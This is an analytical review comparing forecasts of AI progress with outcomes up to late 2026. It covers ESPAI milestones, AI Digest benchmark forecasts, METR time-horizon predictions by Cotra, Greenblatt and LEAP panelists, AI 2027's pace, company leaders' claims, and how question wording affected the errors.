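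Other evidence is less one-sided. The website AI Digest ran a forecasting survey around the start of 2025, and a year later Epoch AI found that the survey's median forecasts were close to the actual results on several benchmarks. Greenblatt first thought very fast progress was plausible, then expected less progress than occurred. The table lists the main predictions about software and related skills. It gives the latest known figure for questions about the end of 2026, which are still open.

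| Forecaster | When | Question | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI respondents | 2016 | 50% date for writing simple Python programs | 2026 | Reached by 2023 |
| ESPAI respondents | October 2023 | 50% date for building a website that handles payments | 2028 | Probably feasible by 2026 |
| ESPAI respondents | October 2023 | 50% date for fine-tuning a language model | 2028 | Probably feasible by the end of 2025 |
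| AI Digest forecasters | Around the start of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest forecasters | Around the start of 2025 | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest forecasters | Around the start of 2025 | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Greenblatt | Early 2025 | 50% horizon, August 2025 | 8 hours "plausible" | 2.3 hours |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Early 2025 | When AI will write 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Not by then |
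| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Greenblatt | Autumn 2025 | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 16 hours | 17.4 hours by April |
| METR staff | Late 2025 | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | About 22 hours | 17.4 hours by April |
| LEAP experts | November–December 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), end of 2026 | 14% | 33% or 53%, almost a year early |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | 17.4 hours by April |
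| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |

### Time horizons

Cotra (2026) made the 24-hour forecast when the longest measured 50% horizon was just under five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. At that rate they would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December, and Cotra guessed a little higher because growth might have sped up. Seven weeks later, after METR measured Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year and raised the guess to over 100 hours.

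METR's published figures can't confirm either number. The longest estimate Malo and colleagues found in October was 17.4 hours, for a model released in April. If the horizon doubled every seven months from that release, it would reach about 38 hours by December; if it doubled every four months, it would reach about 70. In January, Cotra's 80th-percentile forecast was a horizon too long for METR to pin down, but "probably around 40 hours" in reality. The true figure is probably near the top of Cotra's range or above it. Good forecasters should see one result in five land above their 80th percentile, so one such result wouldn't show that Cotra is badly calibrated.

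METR's own staff expected much the same. In an informal poll in late 2025, when the record was 2 hours 42 minutes, they gave on average a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. Interpolating between the two on a logarithmic scale gives a median of about 22 hours. Only ten people answered one question and twelve the other. One person who replied to the results online thought a median of 20 hours looked well above the trend, since it needed almost three doublings in about a year. The staff also gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours, and their doubt proved justified.

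The clearest miss is in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, where Greenblatt took METR's trend to imply a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026. One model reached both in April, eight months early, with estimated horizons of 17.4 and 3.1 hours.

LEAP's forecasts could be checked against new data even sooner. The experts' median of 3.4 hours for the 80% horizon implied about 1.2 doublings in eight months, and the superforecasters' 3.5 hours and the public's 3 hours were similar. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published the figure of 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey closed. Slightly more than one doubling had therefore appeared within three weeks of the survey's opening.

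Officially, however, the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts haven't yet proved too low. If the resolution rule counts only METR's published estimates, and METR doesn't publish a longer 80% horizon by December 31, their medians will count as slightly too high. That result would reflect METR's shortage of long tasks, because almost nobody thinks the best agents have stopped improving since April. Todd's forecast was 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9. At the usual growth rates, the horizon would grow from 3.1 hours in April to between 7 and 12 by December, and would pass eight hours between September 2026 and January 2027. The panel's median dates for passing eight hours were 2028 for superforecasters and 2030 for experts.

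Extending the past trend would also have underestimated progress. Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to the 50% horizons of leading models released before February 2025 and compared it with the eight leading models that followed. All eight were above the trend, typically by a factor of 3.6. If the trend doubled every seven months, as METR's did over the same years, that factor is 1.8 doublings, which puts the models about 13 months ahead of the trend. Malo and colleagues warn that the choice of models, changes in the mix of tasks and measurement problems may all have contributed to the gap.

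Forecasters had information beyond the fitted line, but many used it cautiously. By early 2025 there were signs that growth had sped up in 2024, and Todd recalls not knowing whether the faster pace would last or fall back to the old average. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two rates, but the actual results followed the faster one.

### Programming benchmarks

The experts' forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro failed sooner than any other in the table. They expected the best AI to score 14% on the benchmark's hard problems by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 reached the experts' 2030 figure of 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of that year.

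The hard set had 15 problems, according to a reader who commented on the institute's report, so each is worth 6.7 percentage points. A score of 33% is five problems and 53% is eight. The two sources may have used different models or settings. They may also have used different sets, since the benchmark's problems change over time and the institute's figure is for those from the third quarter of 2025. When the survey opened, the four best models had each solved one hard problem. The median expert in effect predicted two solved problems by the end of 2026 and five by the end of 2030, so the forecast was much too low by either score.

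The size of the error is uncertain, though, because there were only 15 problems. A model that solves 20% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. The same reader noted that the four earlier models had solved three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those that at least one AI had solved, which is a smaller advance than the rise from 7% to 33% suggests.

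The AI Digest survey's forecasts were much more accurate. Epoch AI counted 421 forecasters, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Most had come to the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. The median forecasts were nearly exact on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasts were too low by about 13 points on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and by 20 points on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks.

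Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to everyday software engineering. Their median forecast was 88%, but the best model scored 80.9%. Some had argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark is half solved, and that AI companies train hard for this one. Epoch AI agrees with both arguments and is puzzled that scores did not rise further. All the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, so the median forecaster expected one model to do better than all of them combined.

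Most of these forecasters also had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. They made up 275 of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 72%. Cotra answered a week before the announcement and underestimated FrontierMath, but overestimated almost every other benchmark and still finished third. The RE-Bench result is also inexact, because it comes from a model tested on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher.

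### Predictions that were too fast

The best-documented overestimate is *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, AI had covered roughly six and a half months of the scenario in the ten months since its publication. A later note raised the figure to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. By then they had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the last rise may come from that change.

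*AI 2027* made one of its worst misses on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the *AI 2027* team's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the team's published graph, which contained an error.

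As Todd points out, *AI 2027* described the course of events its creators thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so none of this means that they expected progress to be too fast overall. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI progressing at 75% of the scenario's pace would produce an Automated Coder in mid-2027. Lifland's own median in April 2025, for a slightly harder coding milestone, was 2030. If that 75% pace holds, the scenario was too early and Lifland's median was too late.

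Within a year, Greenblatt's forecasts had proved too fast in some cases and too slow in others. At the start of 2025, there seemed to be good arguments for very fast progress, which might have brought the 50% horizon to eight hours by August. The best model that month, GPT-5, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt cut the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Greenblatt also predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years.

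At that rate, the horizon would have been just under five hours in February 2026, but METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. By spring, Redwood Research had published Greenblatt's new estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028, which was just under 30%, slightly above his original estimate. The eight-hour horizon had arrived about six months later than in the fast scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo also moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again. Both changes were reasonable responses to the latest models, but they suggest that careful forecasters can overreact to a few months of data.

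Company leaders have made the boldest predictions. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90% of code between June and September that year. Greenblatt judged that this had not happened, though the details were complicated. Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected horizons of several days in 2026, which may prove about right, at least at a 50% success rate on METR-style tasks.

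Anthropic's main prediction is still open. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", which would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* (2025) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as still calling it "buildable end of 2026" that August. Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance and estimated that, for it to happen, agents would need to succeed by September 2026 at most engineering tasks inside an AI company that take a person many months. In November, OpenAI's agents were still failing about half of the two- to four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them. The companies and tasks differ, but the gap is so large that Anthropic's date looks too early.

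### ESPAI's milestones

Surveys of AI researchers have a longer record, though their milestones are harder to score. After ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. But the researchers' median date for AI writing short Python programs was 2026, and GPT-4 could do this in 2023.

No one seems to have tested the 2023 survey's two software milestones exactly as written. The closest evidence on building a website that handles payments is Vibe Code Bench, in which models create web applications from short specifications. Malo and colleagues report average scores of 86–92% for nine recent models in October 2026. Those scores are for working functions, not finished sites, and the test supplies a prepared environment. But the ESPAI milestone requires only that the task be feasible, and by that standard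 AI has probably reached it already. The other milestone is fine-tuning a language model. RE-Bench includes a task of this kind, and by the end of 2025 the best average score on the benchmark was above that of human experts.

Both milestones therefore seem to have arrived about two years before the survey's 2028 date. This is only weak evidence that ESPAI's respondents underestimated the pace of AI progress in software, because someone who gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2028 must also give it some chance by 2026, perhaps one in three.

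Forecasts about mathematics were much further off. In December 2024, the median forecast among over a thousand researchers was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, about the equations of fluid motion, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who had predicted such progress.

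### Was nearly everyone too slow?

Todd's conclusion holds for most of the predictions about 2026. The record for 2025 is mixed: forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified, about right for RE-Bench and too low for Cybench. The change came from a run of unusually strong models that appeared between November 2025 and April 2026. Cotra, METR's staff, Greenblatt and LEAP's panelists all made predictions about the same chart, and the same few models exceeded or nearly exceeded all of them. Counting these as four separate failures exaggerates the evidence, because anyone who missed the acceleration would have got all four wrong. The same problem applies to the eight models in the test by Malo and colleagues. If the models were independent, all eight would be above the line by luck only once in 256 times, but a single lasting speed-up would also put them all there.

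A September 2025 paper from the Forecasting Research Institute found that, in earlier years, both subject experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Open Philanthropy found the same for benchmarks in an AI tournament on Metaculus that paid for accuracy. Forecasters often seem to underestimate benchmark scores, though not always, as the AI Digest survey shows.

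Reviewing forecasts before their deadline also makes cautious forecasters look worse. A forecast of 14% by the end of 2026 is clearly too low once a model reaches 33% a year early, but a forecast of 90% could still come true if the best model is at 50% in October. Todd was writing with two months of the year left, when many underestimates had already been proved wrong but overestimates for December could not yet be.

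The choice of questions also affects how forecasts fare, because people tend to write questions about skills that are easy to test, and AI companies can train for those. In August 2026, Cotra (2026) revisited ten other predictions from January and judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than expected. Cotra added that the milestones had been chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Models had beaten a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they were still far from being able to plan a 100-guest wedding.

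Those ten predictions also show that a forecaster can be surprised without being poorly calibrated. Cotra had given five tasks about an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year and five harder ones about 20%. If those probabilities were right, we would expect AI to do about four of the first group and one of the second. By mid-August, it had clearly done two of the likelier tasks and probably a third. It had arguably also done one of the less likely ones, writing a publishable mathematics paper, although it may not yet explain its proofs well enough. With four and a half months to go, that is close to what the probabilities implied.

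Outside benchmarks, forecasters badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. The AI Digest group overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

Even perfect forecasts of benchmark scores would be weak evidence that a forecaster is right about projects that last months. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The AI Futures Project remarked that, taken naively, accurate benchmark forecasts from a group with a median of 2030 suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. The same reasoning would support the later group's dates too. The two groups disagree largely about how far benchmark scores carry over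 to real work. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research on a codebase with millions of lines.

Later models were roughly a year ahead of METR's older trend, so forecasters who had relied on that trend should have made their dates for METR-style tasks about a year earlier. The evidence doesn't provide a similar figure for projects in which an agent has to find out what the customer wants.

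### Does wording explain any of the errors?

Some of the errors may come from outdated figures in the questions. The AI Digest survey asked for the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. It gave $4.7 billion as the current value, but the OpenAI figure was four months old. Epoch AI estimates that the correct starting value was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, so even on that generous assumption, the outdated figure explains less than a quarter of the error. The rest came from revenue growing to almost five times its starting value in one year.

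LEAP's question about the 80% horizon may have had the same problem. The survey listed the record as 1.5 hours, but a model with about twice that horizon came out the same month. The median forecast was about 2.3 times the listed record. The same growth from 3.1 hours would have given about seven hours, slightly above Todd's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute could check this by comparing panelists who answered before May 8 with those who answered after, though only three days of the survey were left by then.

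Misreading the question seems to have mattered less. Cotra initially blamed a poor revenue forecast on confusing annualized revenue with the total for the year. But the forecast was a multiple of the survey's starting figure, which was already annualized, so the confusion made no difference. Of the 33 written explanations that Epoch AI examined, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full year.

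The resolution rule made LEAP's LiveCodeBench forecast more likely to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute says that GPT-5.2's result guarantees a final value of at least 33%, even if models do worse on later sets of problems. The final value is therefore the highest score on any set, so one easy set or lucky run can raise it permanently. A forecaster thinking of a typical score would have guessed too low. That might explain one or two problems out of 15, but hardly the whole gap between the two that experts expected and the eight in Todd's figure.

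The answer format can't explain why the forecasts about mathematics failed. Another format might have moved ESPAI's date of 2054 somewhat earlier or later, but Todd gave a probability for a named year and was also far off.

Greenblatt's largest error was to underestimate how much longer agents' horizons are on easy-to-verify tasks than on METR's, and this error does depend on how one describes the task. A forecast for "software tasks" in general would have been too cautious for easy-to-verify tasks even if it was right for METR's. A commenter on the Redwood Research essay thought the months-long projects succeeded mainly because they were easy to divide into pieces and hand out, rather than because they were easy to verify. If so, agents should do much worse on long projects that a large team of newcomers couldn't share, even when the result is easy to check.
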